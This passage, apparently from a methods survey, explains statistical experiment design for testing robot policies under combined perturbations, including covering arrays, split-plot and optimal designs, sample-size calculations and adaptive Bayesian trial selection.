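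Some pairs of settings may be impossible, such as a lamp position and a lamp angle that together leave the object in darkness. Finding the smallest array then becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. With only six or seven families, a computer can still find the smallest array.

Covering arrays suit software because many faults depend on only a few settings and reappear whenever those settings are used. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses of fault reports in which pairwise testing could detect over 70% of faults and three-way testing about 90%.

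A robot policy may fail in any cell, including the nominal one, so a single failure doesn't show that a pair of families caused it. Running more trials in each cell gives six reliable success rates, but there are eight unknowns even without interactions: the nominal rate and the separate effects of the seven families. Also, eight of the 21 pairs are on together only in cell 1, where even a robust policy might do badly. If the policy's nominal success rate is 95% and each family alone lowers it to 80%, it will fail about seven in ten trials there.

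Covering arrays may also be slow to find failures. Wan and Wang compared several ways of choosing 25 of 400 combinations for the two Qwen models. Of the questions that failed under some combination, pairwise covering arrays found 53% and 57%, compared with 43% and 44% for random selection. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% and 68%, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80% for both. Covering arrays spread tests evenly over mild and strong changes, but most failures occurred in a smaller part of the grid.

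Testing only maximum-strength changes also missed failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations of maximum-strength changes, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed under a combination with at least one milder change. An evaluator could use a covering array as a quick first check for severe failures, but needs a factorial design to measure ρ.

### Adding a middle severity

On-off designs cannot show whether success falls steadily with severity or only beyond some point. Testing every combination of six families at three levels each would take 3⁶ = 729 cells. The designs in Jones and Nachtsheim's *A Class of Three-Level Designs for Definitive Screening* (2011) need only 2k + 1 cells for k factors, so six families would take 13.

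The cells come in mirrored pairs. In the first pair of the six-factor design, both cells have the first factor at its middle level. One cell has the second factor high and the other four low, and its mirror image has the second low and the other four high. Each later pair has a different factor at its middle level, and the last cell has all six at their middle levels.

Mirroring separates the individual effects from pair interactions. Reversing the sign of every setting reverses each individual effect but leaves the product of any two settings unchanged, so pair interactions cancel when one mirrored cell's result is subtracted from the other's. Curvature also cancels, because it depends on the square of a setting.

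The pair interactions overlap with one another and with the curvature effects, but never completely. Thirteen cells cannot determine all 28 coefficients in a model with six separate effects, six curvature effects, 15 pair interactions and a baseline, so Jones and Nachtsheim assume that most of the coefficients are zero. If only three factors matter, the design can estimate all their separate effects, curvature and pair interactions. The LIBERO-Plus results make it risky to assume that most coefficients are zero for robot policies.

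This design also suits perturbation tests poorly. If low means no perturbation, middle means moderate and high means strong, none of the 13 cells is nominal. Some have four strong perturbations and one moderate one, which could push success close to zero. The design also assumes that measurement errors are normally distributed with equal variance, but the variance of a measured success rate depends on the rate itself. The evaluator can add nominal trials and analyse the results on the log-odds scale, but cells where every trial fails will still give little information.

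The original design requires every factor to have a numerical scale, which reworded instructions lack. Jones and Nachtsheim later extended it to allow two-level categorical factors. The design is most useful for deciding which families need a closer look at severity, while a half fraction is better for measuring ρ.

### Families that are slow to change

The order of cells also affects how long a test on hardware takes. A program can add image noise instantly, but moving a camera mount or changing the table's height may take several minutes. Suppose either change, or both together, takes ten minutes. If the evaluator runs the 32 cells of the half fraction in random order, finishing all 20 trials of one cell before starting the next, they will have to adjust the camera, the table or both about 24 times. That adds about four hours to nearly 11 hours of trials.

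A split-plot design groups the cells by their slow settings. The name comes from farm trials, where a treatment such as irrigation applies to a whole field while smaller plots within the field get different seeds. In the robot test, the camera and table have four combined settings, each with eight cells of the half fraction. The evaluator could set up each combination twice, on different days, and run ten trials in each of its eight cells every time. This still gives 640 trials, but the slow settings change only seven times, which takes 70 minutes. Both the order of the set-ups and the order of the eight cells within each set-up should be random.

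Changing the slow families only between set-ups makes the estimates of their effects less precise. A camera never returns to exactly the same place, and other conditions drift between set-ups. Suppose these differences shift the success rate by 5 percentage points (one standard deviation) from one set-up to the next. The standard error of the lighting effect is about 4 points, because each set-up includes trials with and without the lighting perturbation. For the camera effect it is about 5.3 points, because the comparison is between only four set-ups and four others. Treating all 640 trials as independent would give 4 points for both and make the camera estimate look more precise than it is.

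A split-plot design still estimates the interaction between camera and lighting precisely, because the evaluator measures the lighting effect within each set-up and then compares it between camera positions. An accident that shifts every success rate in a set-up by the same amount cancels out. The design is therefore well suited to crossing a slow family with quick ones. Crossing two slow families is harder, because if the evaluator sets up each combination of camera and table only once, an apparent interaction between them could be an accident of a single set-up, so the plan repeats each combination.

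### VLA-GAUGE's search for damaging combinations

VLA-GAUGE chooses its combinations by how much they harm performance. Xiao and colleagues began with 268 parameter values for 11 visual, spatial and control perturbation factors. They tested 12 policies but chose the combinations using only π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, the two that did best without perturbations. Each ran every value in 18 scenarios of varied difficulty, for a total of 4,824 perturbed tasks per policy.

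They scored each result by the share of unperturbed performance that the policy kept, where 100 means no loss. For each attribute, such as the camera's height, they kept the values that lowered the average score most and those that best separated the two policies. They then combined factors in two rounds:

1. They tested all seven combinations of the three categories, with each category represented by its most damaging factor. They kept one combination of each size, from one category to three.
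2. Within each of those, they started with the least damaging factor from every category and added the others one by one, from least to most damaging. This gave 15 factor combinations, of which they again kept one for each number of categories.

To choose among combinations, Xiao and colleagues turned each policy's score R into a loss, D = 1 − R/100, with negative losses set to zero. They then took the harmonic mean of the two policies' losses, which is high only if both losses are high. If the policies score 70 and 30 under one combination, their losses are 0.3 and 0.7, and the harmonic mean is 0.42. If both score 1 under another, the mean is 0.99. The criterion ranks the second combination higher, although only the first separates the policies.

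Their safeguard against saturation excludes a combination only when both reference policies score exactly zero. It removed two of the 15 combinations, but it would keep one that left both policies with a score of 1. The reference policies are also the two strongest, so a combination that barely passes may leave weaker policies with almost no successes.

Xiao and colleagues ran the three retained combinations on all 270 scenarios with all 12 policies, at 50 trials per scenario.

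| Factors combined | Categories | Average score of the 12 policies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (action noise, starting state) | 1 | 16.5 | 52.4 (X-VLA) |
| 4 (including object size and image shift) | 2 | 8.5 | 17.7 (π0.5) |
| 8 (including background and occlusion) | 3 | 2.9 | 7.7 (GR00T N1.5) |

Of the 36 results, 34 were at or below 17.7, which leaves little room to rank the policies. The ranking under eight factors also depends on the choice of score. GR00T N1.5 kept more of its performance than π0.5 (7.7% versus 4.9%), but its average success rate without perturbations was much lower (14.2% versus 57.0%). If those shares apply to the averages, GR00T N1.5 succeeded in about 1.1% of perturbed trials and π0.5 in about 2.8%. Differences this small may be statistically clear with 13,500 trials per policy for each combination, but an evaluator with 20 trials on a real arm would probably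 see no successes from GR00T N1.5 and at most one from π0.5.

Xiao and colleagues report that performance worsens as the number of categories rises from one to three. But the number of factors also rises, from two to four to eight, so either change could explain the drop. The three final tests also can't show whether the factors interact, because not all 12 policies were tested on each component factor separately at the same values. Adding factors in a single order shows the effect of each factor given the ones already added, but not its effect in another order.

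The search is useful for finding conditions that defeat strong policies. For comparing policies, it would be better to choose combinations that give the reference policies intermediate success rates and, where possible, a large gap between them. Xiao and colleagues looked for such gaps when choosing single parameter values, but not when choosing combinations.

To test whether the search could also guide training, they collected 11,250 successful demonstrations under variants of the four-factor combination and fine-tuned π0.5 on them. This raised its score under that combination by 31.8 points on 11 scenarios held out of training. Fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus's larger single-factor dataset raised the score by only 10.9 points.

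This comparison rules out the amount of data as the reason for the larger gain. Xiao and colleagues also kept the training and test scenarios separate and used new starting states for the final test. But their training data came from the same benchmark as the test and included the tested combination itself, along with variants that changed one of its four values. The LIBERO-Plus data came from a different benchmark and overlapped only partly with the tested combination, varying the camera view but not action noise. The larger gain could therefore come from more relevant tasks, more relevant perturbations or training on combinations. Isolating the effect of combinations would require comparing two copies of π0.5 that differed only in whether training varied the same four factors separately or together.

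## Computing an optimal design before testing

The designs above give every chosen cell the same number of trials. That works well when all measurements have the same error, but the error of a success rate depends on the rate itself. An optimal design accounts for this. The evaluator specifies a model of success, the feasible cells and the aim of the test, and a computer works out how many trials each cell should get, possibly none.

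### From a model to an information matrix

The model expresses the success rate in every cell through a few unknown numbers. For a camera and a lighting perturbation, a log-odds model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + β12x1x2.

Here x1 is 1 with the camera moved and 0 otherwise, x2 does the same for lighting, and β12 is the interaction.

A trial is informative only about the unknowns that affect its cell. With just the camera moved, these are β0 and β1, which the vector f = (1, 1, 0, 0) records. Atkinson and Woods give the information from one trial as p(1 − p)·f fᵀ, a square table with a row and a column for each unknown. Adding these tables over all trials gives the information matrix,

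M = Σ n_c p_c(1 − p_c) f_c f_cᵀ,

where n_c is the number of trials in cell c. The inverse of M approximates the variances and covariances of the estimates.

Take the policy from the earlier example, which succeeds in 95% of nominal trials, 80% with either family perturbed and 50% with both. One trial in each of the four cells gives this matrix:

| | β0 | β1 | β2 | β12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β0 | 0.6175 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
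| β1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| β2 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| β12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row comes entirely from the trial with both families perturbed. Inverting the matrix gives a variance of 37.6 for the estimate of β12. With 100 trials per cell, the variance falls to 0.376, but the standard error is still 0.61, compared with an interaction of only 0.17 on this scale.

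### Turning the matrix into one number

One design may estimate the camera effect better while another estimates the interaction better, so the evaluator needs a criterion for choosing between them. Statisticians label the common criteria with letters.

| Criterion | What the best design does | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| D | Maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the joint confidence region | Learning about all the effects together |
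| A | Minimises the average variance of the estimates | Reporting each effect separately |
| I | Minimises the average variance of the predicted success rates over chosen cells | Predicting success under deployment conditions |
| Ds | Minimises the joint confidence region for some of the unknowns | Measuring the interactions |
| T | Maximises the misfit that remains after refitting a rival model | Telling two models apart |

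The choice of optimality criterion matters because the best design for estimating effects may not be the best for predicting success, as *Bayesian Experimental Design* (Chaloner and Verdinelli, 1995) points out. Testing whether a policy copes with combinations of perturbations calls for Ds- or T-optimality.

According to *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012), Atkinson and Fedorov introduced T-optimality in 1975. The evaluator assumes that one model is true and calculates the success rate p_c that it predicts in each cell. The rival model predicts r_c(β), where its unknowns β can take any values. If w_c is the share of trials in cell c, the criterion is

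T = min over β of Σ w_c [p_c − r_c(β)]².

The best design makes this minimum as large as possible. If the evaluator ran only the cell with both families perturbed, a model without an interaction could fit the 50% success rate with larger separate effects, and T would be zero. The design must include other cells that rule out those larger effects. The formula assumes equal measurement errors, so for success rates the evaluator should divide each squared gap by the variance of a trial in that cell.

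For linear models, the T-optimal design maximises the power of the test between the two models, as Atkinson explains in a paper on enzyme reactions. If the models differ by a single interaction term, the T-optimal and Ds-optimal designs are the same. T-optimality is more useful when neither model is a special case of the other, such as when one multiplies the separate effects and the other adds them on the log-odds scale.

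A T-optimal design can depend heavily on its assumptions. Under the two hypotheses set out earlier, the gap between the robust and the interpolating policy is widest, at 39 points, when a test perturbs four families. The criterion would therefore tend to favour groups of four, but the 39-point figure assumes that groups of three or more have no effect beyond that of their pairs.

### The best split for four cells

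Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point additive interaction in the running example, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The estimate is s11 − s10 − s01 + s00, and if the trials are independent its variance is the sum of s(1 − s)/n over the four cells. The true interaction has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero, of which 1.96 come from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The standard error can therefore be at most 15/2.80 = 5.35 points. With n trials in every cell,

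(0.0475 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.25)/n = 0.0535²,

so n is about 215 and the total is about 860. At one minute per trial, that is more than 14 hours for one pair of families.

Social science experiments can require similar sample sizes. In *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response*, Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025) analysed a pilot study that emailed 96 lawyers and varied the client's apparent race, gender and income. They calculate that the full study would need 768 lawyers to have an 80% chance of detecting two separate effects and one interaction, all as large as in the pilot.

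The best split is slightly unequal. On the additive scale, the variance is smallest when each cell gets trials in proportion to √(s(1 − s)), the standard deviation of a single outcome. The trials should be proportional to √((1 − s)/s) on the multiplicative scale and to 1/√(s(1 − s)) on the log-odds scale. The table gives the best splits and the total number of trials needed for the same power.

| Scale | Nominal | Each family alone | Both families | Total, equal split | Total, best split | Saving |
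|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 14% | 26% | 33% | 860 | 800 | 7% |
| Multiplicative | 10% | 22% | 45% | 550 | 440 | 20% |
| Log-odds | 40% | 22% | 17% | 39,900 | 35,700 | 11% |

The log-odds totals are enormous because the policy's 50% success is so close to the 46% that this scale predicts without an interaction.

The nominal cell needs relatively few trials on the additive scale but relatively many on the log-odds scale. After 100 trials, a success rate near 95% has a standard error of about 2 points, compared with 5 points for a rate near 50%. But near 95%, a small change in the rate is a large change in the odds. Two extra successes in 100 trials raise the log-odds from 2.94 to 3.48 if the policy had 95 successes, but only from 0 to 0.08 if it had 50.

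Using the split for the wrong scale adds more trials than the right one saves. Testing the additive interaction with the log-odds split would take about 1,065 trials, roughly 200 more than with equal cells. The split must also match the statistical test. When comparing only two success rates, the usual formula, Neyman allocation, gives more trials to the more variable cell. *Revisiting Optimal Allocations for Binary Responses* (2025) derives the corresponding rule for the score test, which pools the two cells to estimate the variance. This rule swaps the two shares. For success rates of 95% and 50%, Neyman allocation puts 30% of the trials in the first cell, while the score-test rule puts 70% there.

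An equal split avoids these problems and loses little efficiency. *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011) finds that an equal split is optimal or nearly so for comparing two success rates. It is also exactly D-optimal for the four-cell model, whatever the success rates are. The determinant of M in that model is the product of n_c·p_c(1 − p_c) over the four cells, and for a fixed total number of trials this product is largest when every n_c is the same. *Optimal Designs for 2^k Factorial Experiments with Binary Response* (Yang, Mandal and Majumdar, 2011) shows that an equal split is D-optimal for any model with as many unknowns as cells in use.

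### Designing without knowing the success rates

The best split depends on the success rates, which the test is meant to measure. A locally optimal design assumes that a guess at those rates is correct. A prior-averaged design assigns a probability to each of several possible sets of rates and gives the best average result across them.

Suppose the evaluator wants to measure the additive interaction and is sure of every rate except the nominal one, which is equally likely to be 99% or 85%. A split optimised for 99% puts 7% of the trials in the nominal cell. Minimising the average variance over the two possibilities raises that share to 17%. The table compares the number of trials each split needs with the number an equal split needs.

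| Split | If the nominal rate is 99% | If the nominal rate is 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for 99% | 16% fewer | 29% more |
| Averaged over both rates | 10% fewer | The same |

The averaged split gives up some of the possible saving but avoids the large loss. Chaloner and Verdinelli treat design more generally as a decision under uncertainty. The experimenter assigns a value, or utility, to each possible result, averages it over the possible data and the possible values of the unknowns, and picks the design with the highest average.

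The probabilities can come from earlier tests. Chaloner and Verdinelli describe a laboratory that ran 54 similar experiments on one drug to measure the potency of different batches. They use the 54 results as a prior for designing the next experiment. Someone who has tested several versions of a policy could use their success rates in the same way, although a version trained on new data may behave differently.

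Averaging over a prior can take a lot of computing, so Yang and colleagues replace each cell's weight, p(1 − p) in the log-odds model, with its average under the prior, then find the best design for those weights. In an example with three factors, this took 2.4 seconds instead of 122, and the resulting design was 99.98% as efficient as the one from the full calculation. An equal split over all eight cells was 94% as efficient.

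That example also shows how a wrong model can mislead. The model assumed that the factors did not interact and that each could only move the success rate in a known direction, much as an evaluator might expect perturbations to lower success. The resulting design gave no trials to the cell with every factor favourable or the cell with every factor unfavourable, which in a robot test would be the nominal cell and the cell with everything perturbed.

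The same thing happens with two families. In *Optimal Designs for Two-Level Factorial Experiments with Binary Response*, Mandal, Yang and Majumdar (2010) prove that, with four cells and no interaction, the D-optimal design drops a cell if 1/(p(1 − p)) is at least as large there as in the other three cells together. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of nominal trials and 80% of trials with either perturbation alone, and the log-odds model predicts 46% for the pair. The nominal cell then meets the condition (21.1 against 16.5), so the optimal design splits the trials equally among the other three cells. An equal split over all four is 91% as efficient as this design.

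Dropping the nominal cell would be a bad mistake here. A model with three unknowns always fits three cells perfectly, so no result could reveal an interaction. Mandal and colleagues advise against leaving out a cell based only on assumed values, and recommend the equal split when there is no good basis for a guess. When no cell meets their condition, that split loses at most about 5.5% in efficiency.

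### Searching for the cells

Moving trials around the same four cells saves at most a fifth in the running example, and less if the guess is poor. With 64 or 128 possible cells, deciding which ones to use can save more. Yang and colleagues describe an exchange algorithm for this:

1. Start with any allocation of the trials that lets the model estimate all its unknowns.
2. Pick two cells and keep their combined number of trials fixed. Find the division between the two that gives the largest determinant.
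3. Do the same for every other pair of cells, in random order, and repeat until no exchange helps.

In the four-cell model, two cells with 10 and 30 trials would get 20 each. In larger models, some cells end up with no trials. The algorithm can get stuck at a design that no single exchange improves, especially with few trials and many cells, so running it from several random starting points is sensible. Yang and colleagues give a faster method that adjusts one cell's share at a time and rescales the rest. For seven factors and no interactions, it found each design in less than a second on an ordinary computer.

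The evaluator can check whether a design is D-optimal without searching again. Atkinson and Woods describe a test that multiplies each cell's weight by the variance of its predicted log-odds, with the design scaled to one trial. If the design is optimal, this product is no larger than the number of unknowns in the model for any cell. A cell with a larger product should get more trials.

The search can leave out impossible combinations and allow for the time or money each trial takes. Chaloner and Verdinelli note that the experimenter can fix the total cost instead of the number of observations. If the limit is time, a trial that requires moving the camera mount could count as several minutes, and one that only adds image noise as one minute. This assumes that the camera is moved separately for each trial. When one move serves many trials, as in a split-plot design, the evaluator has to assign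 the time to the whole set-up instead of to each trial.

An experiment on removing odour from algae-based plastics gives some idea of how much it helps to choose combinations well. The engineers tested eight of the 16 combinations of four factors, with five runs each. Yang and colleagues used only the expected direction of three of the effects to find a design that spread the 40 runs over 13 combinations. They then simulated 1,000 sets of effects consistent with those expectations. Their design was on average 67% as efficient as the best design for each set, and the engineers' design was 48% as efficient, so the engineers' design would need roughly 40% more runs for the same precision. Their model had no interactions, and an evaluator who wants to measure all 15 pairwise interactions can leave out fewer combinations.

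### How much matched trials can save

The figure of 860 trials assumes that every trial has its own starting state. If the evaluator instead runs all four cells from each starting state, they can calculate an interaction score for that state,

D = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00,

where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average of D is the additive interaction, and its variance is Var(D)/n for n starting states. Suppose a policy behaves the same way every time it faces a given state, and 100 states produce these outcomes:

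| Starting states | Nominal | Camera | Lighting | Both | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Success | Success | Success | Success | 0 |
| 15 | Success | Success | Success | Failure | −1 |
| 15 | Success | Failure | Success | Failure | 0 |
| 15 | Success | Success | Failure | Failure | 0 |
| 5 | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure | 0 |

The success rates are still 95%, 80%, 80% and 50%, and the interaction is still −15 points. But the variance of D is 0.15 − 0.15² = 0.1275, compared with 0.6175 for four unmatched trials. The evaluator needs about 45 starting states, or 180 trials, instead of 860. The normal approximation is rough with so few states, and an exact sign test would need about 210 trials.

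The saving depends on whether the perturbations cause failures from the same states. If the camera and the lighting each cause failures from the same 15 states, and 30 other states fail only when the two are combined, the success rates don't change but the variance of D rises to 0.4275. The test then takes about 600 trials. Randomness in the policy also reduces the saving. If it halves every covariance between outcomes in the table, the test takes about 520 trials.

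Matching can make the estimate less precise, because the two single-family outcomes enter D with the same sign. If these two always agreed and all other pairs of outcomes were independent, the variance of D would be 0.94 and the evaluator would need about 1,310 trials. This case seems unlikely, since a starting state that is hard under each family alone will usually be hard under the two combined. A small matched pilot would give a rough estimate of how matching affects the variance for a given policy.

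Comparisons between robots benefit from matching too. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, tested two mobile robots in different labs on opening the doors and drawers of randomly arranged shelves. They separate the variation between arrangements, σ², from the trial noise within them, B. For K arrangements per robot and J attempts at each task, with a share q of the arrangements common to both robots, the variance of the difference in success is approximately

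2[(1 − q)σ² + B/J]/K.

Repeating the same arrangements reduces only the second term, so new arrangements are usually better. The formula assumes that a hard arrangement lowers both robots' success equally. Gläßer and colleagues calculate that sharing half the arrangements would lower the smallest detectable difference from 33.3 to 25.6 points for doors, and from 23.2 to 18.3 for drawers. The required number of trials is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so this is equivalent to needing about 40% fewer trials.

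Developers may tune a robot to a fixed set of test arrangements if they know it in advance. To avoid this, the evaluator can draw new starting states for each round of testing and use the same ones in every cell of that round. *Mulligan* takes its starting states from a Sobol sequence, which spreads them evenly over the possible positions and makes the estimate of average success more precise.

The evaluator can also borrow information from simulation. *X4Val* (2026) estimates a real robot's success at stacking blocks more precisely by using simulated trials to learn how success depends on the blocks' starting positions. The gain depends on how closely real and simulated outcomes agree. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that pairs real trials with simulated ones. It saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials when the paired outcomes are strongly correlated, and none when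 the correlation is near zero.

All these calculations fix the number of trials in advance. A test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough may need far fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports reductions of up to 70%.

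## Choosing each trial by expected information

A fixed plan runs every trial allotted to a cell, even when the first few have already made the result clear. An adaptive test uses the results so far to choose the next cell, as the psi method does for the severity of a single family. To do the same for combinations of families, the evaluator needs a model that predicts success in untested cells and a score that ranks cells by how much information a trial in each is expected to provide.

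### The adaptive loop

The evaluator first states what is unknown and gives each possibility a prior probability. The test then follows a loop:

1. Run a few starting trials in cells spread over the whole grid.
2. Fit a surrogate model to all the results so far. For every cell, it gives a predicted success rate and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Score every candidate cell with an acquisition function.
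4. Run a trial in the cell with the highest score.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Liao and colleagues allowed 100 trials and spent the first 30 on randomly chosen configurations. Starting with only five or six would be risky, because a few lucky results could skew the surrogate's predictions, and every later choice would depend on them. They also dropped each configuration from the list after testing it, which suited a policy that behaved consistently. If a policy succeeds in about half its trials in a configuration, one result reveals little, so that configuration should stay on the list.

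### Expected information gain

Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that an experimenter who simply wants to learn should choose the experiment with the highest expected information, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts. Let θ be the unknown, x the cell and y the result of a trial. The information gained from a result is the fall in entropy from the prior to the updated probabilities. Since the result is not known beforehand, Lindley's measure averages over the possible results:

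EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − Σ_y p(y | x) · H[p(θ | y, x)].

A single surprising result can raise the entropy, for instance by turning a confident belief into a 50/50 one, but a trial never raises it on average over the possible results.

Bayes' rule gives a form that is easier to compute. It implies that p(θ | y, x)/p(θ) = p(y | θ, x)/p(y | x), so the evaluator can measure the same quantity through the result instead of the unknown:

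EIG(x) = H[y | x] − Σ_θ p(θ) · H[y | θ, x].

For a trial that either succeeds or fails, this becomes

EIG(x) = h(p̄) − average of h(p_θ), where h(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

Here p_θ is the success rate if θ is true, and p̄ is the average of these rates. The first term is the total uncertainty about the result. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the evaluator knew θ, because the policy itself is unpredictable.

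Suppose the robust and interpolating hypotheses are equally likely, and they predict success rates of 0.65 and 0.35 in a crossed cell. The average is 0.5, so h(p̄) is 1 bit. Both h(0.65) and h(0.35) are 0.934 bits, so the trial's expected information is 1 − 0.934 = 0.066 bits. In a single-family cell where both hypotheses predict 0.80, the entropies are all equal, so the expected information is zero.

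Each success in the crossed cell multiplies the odds in favour of the robust hypothesis by 0.65/0.35 = 1.86, and each failure divides them by the same factor. Five more successes than failures would bring the odds to 22 to 1. Reaching those odds for either hypothesis takes about 15 trials on average. A trial in a cell where the predictions are 0.95 and 0.65 gives more information, 0.11 bits, even though the gap between them is the same, because results near the ceiling are less noisy.

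Expected information can be very slow to compute when the result is a continuous measurement, but *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that the calculation is easy when there are only two possible results. The evaluator draws perhaps 1,000 values of θ from the current probabilities, calculates the success rate each value implies in the cell, and puts these rates into the formula.

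### Surrogate models

A Gaussian process predicts success in a cell from results in similar cells. Liao and colleagues measured the similarity of two configurations x and x′ by

k(x, x′) = σ² · exp(−Σ (x_i − x_i′)²/ℓ_i²),

where σ² is the variance before any trials and ℓ_i is the length scale of family i. A short length scale means that a small change in that family can alter performance a great deal. The model estimates the length scales from the trials, so it also learns which families matter.

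If the noise in one trial has the same variance as the prior, the trial halves the variance in its own cell. It also removes 30% of the variance in a cell half a length scale away and 7% in a cell one length scale away.

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained on the same trials from different random starting weights. Where their predictions disagree, the outcome is still uncertain given the trials run so far. A mixture density network instead outputs several bell curves and a probability for each. This suits progress scores when a policy either completes the task or barely starts it, since the average of 3 and 0.5 describes neither outcome. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator runs this network repeatedly with random parts switched off and compares the predictions.

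Neural networks usually need a lot of data, and the surrogate can't be trained on the policy's training data. Liao and colleagues point out that demonstrations show which actions to take and are mostly successes, so they don't show where the policy will fail.

### Scores for mapping performance

Liao and colleagues compared four acquisition functions, all meant to map performance over the whole grid.

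| Score | Where it sends the next trial |
|---|---|
| Posterior standard deviation | The cell with the most uncertain prediction |
| Integrated posterior variance | The cell whose result would most reduce the average uncertainty over all cells |
| BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) | The cell whose result would reveal most about the surrogate's parameters |
| EPIG (expected predictive information gain) | The cell whose result would reveal most about outcomes in randomly drawn target cells |

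BALD is the expected information gain when θ is the surrogate's parameters. Suppose every network in an ensemble predicts 50% success in one cell, while in another cell half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%. The average prediction is 50% in both. BALD scores the first cell zero, because all the networks make the same prediction, and the second 0.53 bits. A score based on the total uncertainty about the outcome would rank the two cells equally and could waste trials on a policy's randomness.

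The first two scores differ most at the edges of the grid, where the model's uncertainty is highest, as in Letham and colleagues' tests. A trial there does little to reduce uncertainty across the rest of the map, which the integrated variance accounts for. BALD and EPIG can differ for a similar reason. Rainforth and colleagues mention recent arguments that BALD is a poor choice for accurate prediction, because some of the information it gains about the parameters doesn't affect the predictions anyone needs. The evaluator can draw EPIG's target cells from site records, which favours trials that improve predictions for common conditions.

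With a Gaussian process, the choice between scores may matter less than it seems. If the length scales and noise are fixed, the model's uncertainty depends on which cells were tested, not on the results. All four scores would choose the same sequence of cells for a policy that always succeeds as for one that always fails, and BALD would rank cells exactly as the standard deviation does. The results influence the choice only when the evaluator re-estimates the length scales or uses a version of the model built for success-or-failure data, as Letham and colleagues did.

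### Mapping the surface or testing the hypothesis

Even a perfect mapping score can rank the wrong trial first when the goal is to find out whether a policy interpolates. Suppose nobody has tested sensor noise on its own, and the surrogate assigns equal probability to success rates of 90% and 10%. A noise trial would provide an expected 0.53 bits about the map, eight times the 0.066 bits that a trial in the crossed cell would provide about the hypotheses. A mapping score would rank the noise trial first, but that trial wouldn't directly help distinguish the robust hypothesis from the interpolating one, because both make the same predictions for single families.

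To test the hypotheses, the evaluator should let θ stand for which one is true. Neuroscientists also separate choosing between models from estimating one model's parameters when they select stimuli. For choosing between models, *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* scores a stimulus by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is right. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, used this approach to study whether human recall fades with time along a power, exponential or hyperbolic curve. An experimenter cannot tell which curve is right by testing at delays where all three nearly coincide, however precisely they measure recall there.

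The idea is older than these studies. Box and Hill used expected changes in entropy to choose between rival models in 1967, and Meyer, Steinberg and Box later developed a related score for choosing follow-up runs when a fractional factorial design leaves several explanations possible. The eight-cell design discussed earlier has this problem because it could not distinguish an interaction between camera and lighting from one between starting pose and noise.

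Suppose the two explanations are equally likely. Another trial in any of the eight cells would then provide no information. A trial with only the camera perturbed, where the two policies succeed at rates of 80% and 69%, would provide an expected 0.011 bits. One with only the noise perturbed, where the rates are 80% and 92%, would provide 0.024 bits, so the evaluator would need roughly half as many follow-up trials with noise as with the camera. Trials with three families perturbed would provide less than 0.005 bits each. Single-family trials are the best choice here because these two explanations, unlike the robust and interpolating hypotheses, differ in the separate effects they predict.

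An evaluator may also want a single number, such as the average success rate or ρ for a given pair. *Bayesian Optimal Design of Experiments For Inferring The Statistical Expectation* (2018) fits a Gaussian process to the whole function but scores each experiment only by what it would reveal about the function's average. The same method would work for ρ, since every surface that is plausible under the surrogate implies a value of ρ.

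### When the predictions are uncertain

The calculation above treats 0.65 and 0.35 as known, but in practice the evaluator has only estimated how much damage each family does on its own. These separate effects are nuisance parameters, meaning quantities that affect the results but are not what the test is meant to measure.

Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, give the standard treatment, which averages each hypothesis's prediction over its uncertain parameters:

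p(y | x, m) = ∫ p(y | x, θ, m) · p(θ | m) dθ,

where m is the hypothesis and θ now stands for the nuisance parameters. The averages go into the same formula for the expected information.

Suppose nominal success is close to 100%, and two perturbation families are either both mild or both harsh, with equal probability. The interpolating policy succeeds a little over half as often as the robust policy would when both families are applied.

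| | One family perturbed, either policy | Both perturbed, robust | Both perturbed, interpolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 92% | 85% | 45% |
| Harsh | 67% | 45% | 25% |
| Average | 80% | 65% | 35% |

The first trial with both families perturbed is still expected to give 0.066 bits of information about which hypothesis is true, and a single-family trial still gives none. The difference appears if the evaluator keeps running the crossed cell, where the measured rate will settle near 85%, 45% or 25%. A rate of 45% occurs half the time, and it fits a robust policy under harsh perturbations as well as an interpolating policy under mild ones. More crossed trials cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

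The two kinds of cell have then swapped roles. A crossed trial is now expected to give no information, while a single-family trial is expected to give about 0.07 bits, because one explanation now predicts 67% and the other 92%. An adaptive method will detect the swap, provided it updates the probabilities of the nuisance parameters as well as those of the hypotheses after every trial. Rainforth and colleagues recommend updating all the parameters because later choices otherwise ignore part of the data.

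The danger is greater if the evaluator is sure of a wrong value. Suppose they assume the perturbations are mild, when in fact they are harsh and the policy is robust. The true crossed rate is 45%, exactly what the evaluator expects of an interpolating policy. If five of ten trials succeed, they will put the odds at 28 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis, and more crossed trials will usually raise those odds.

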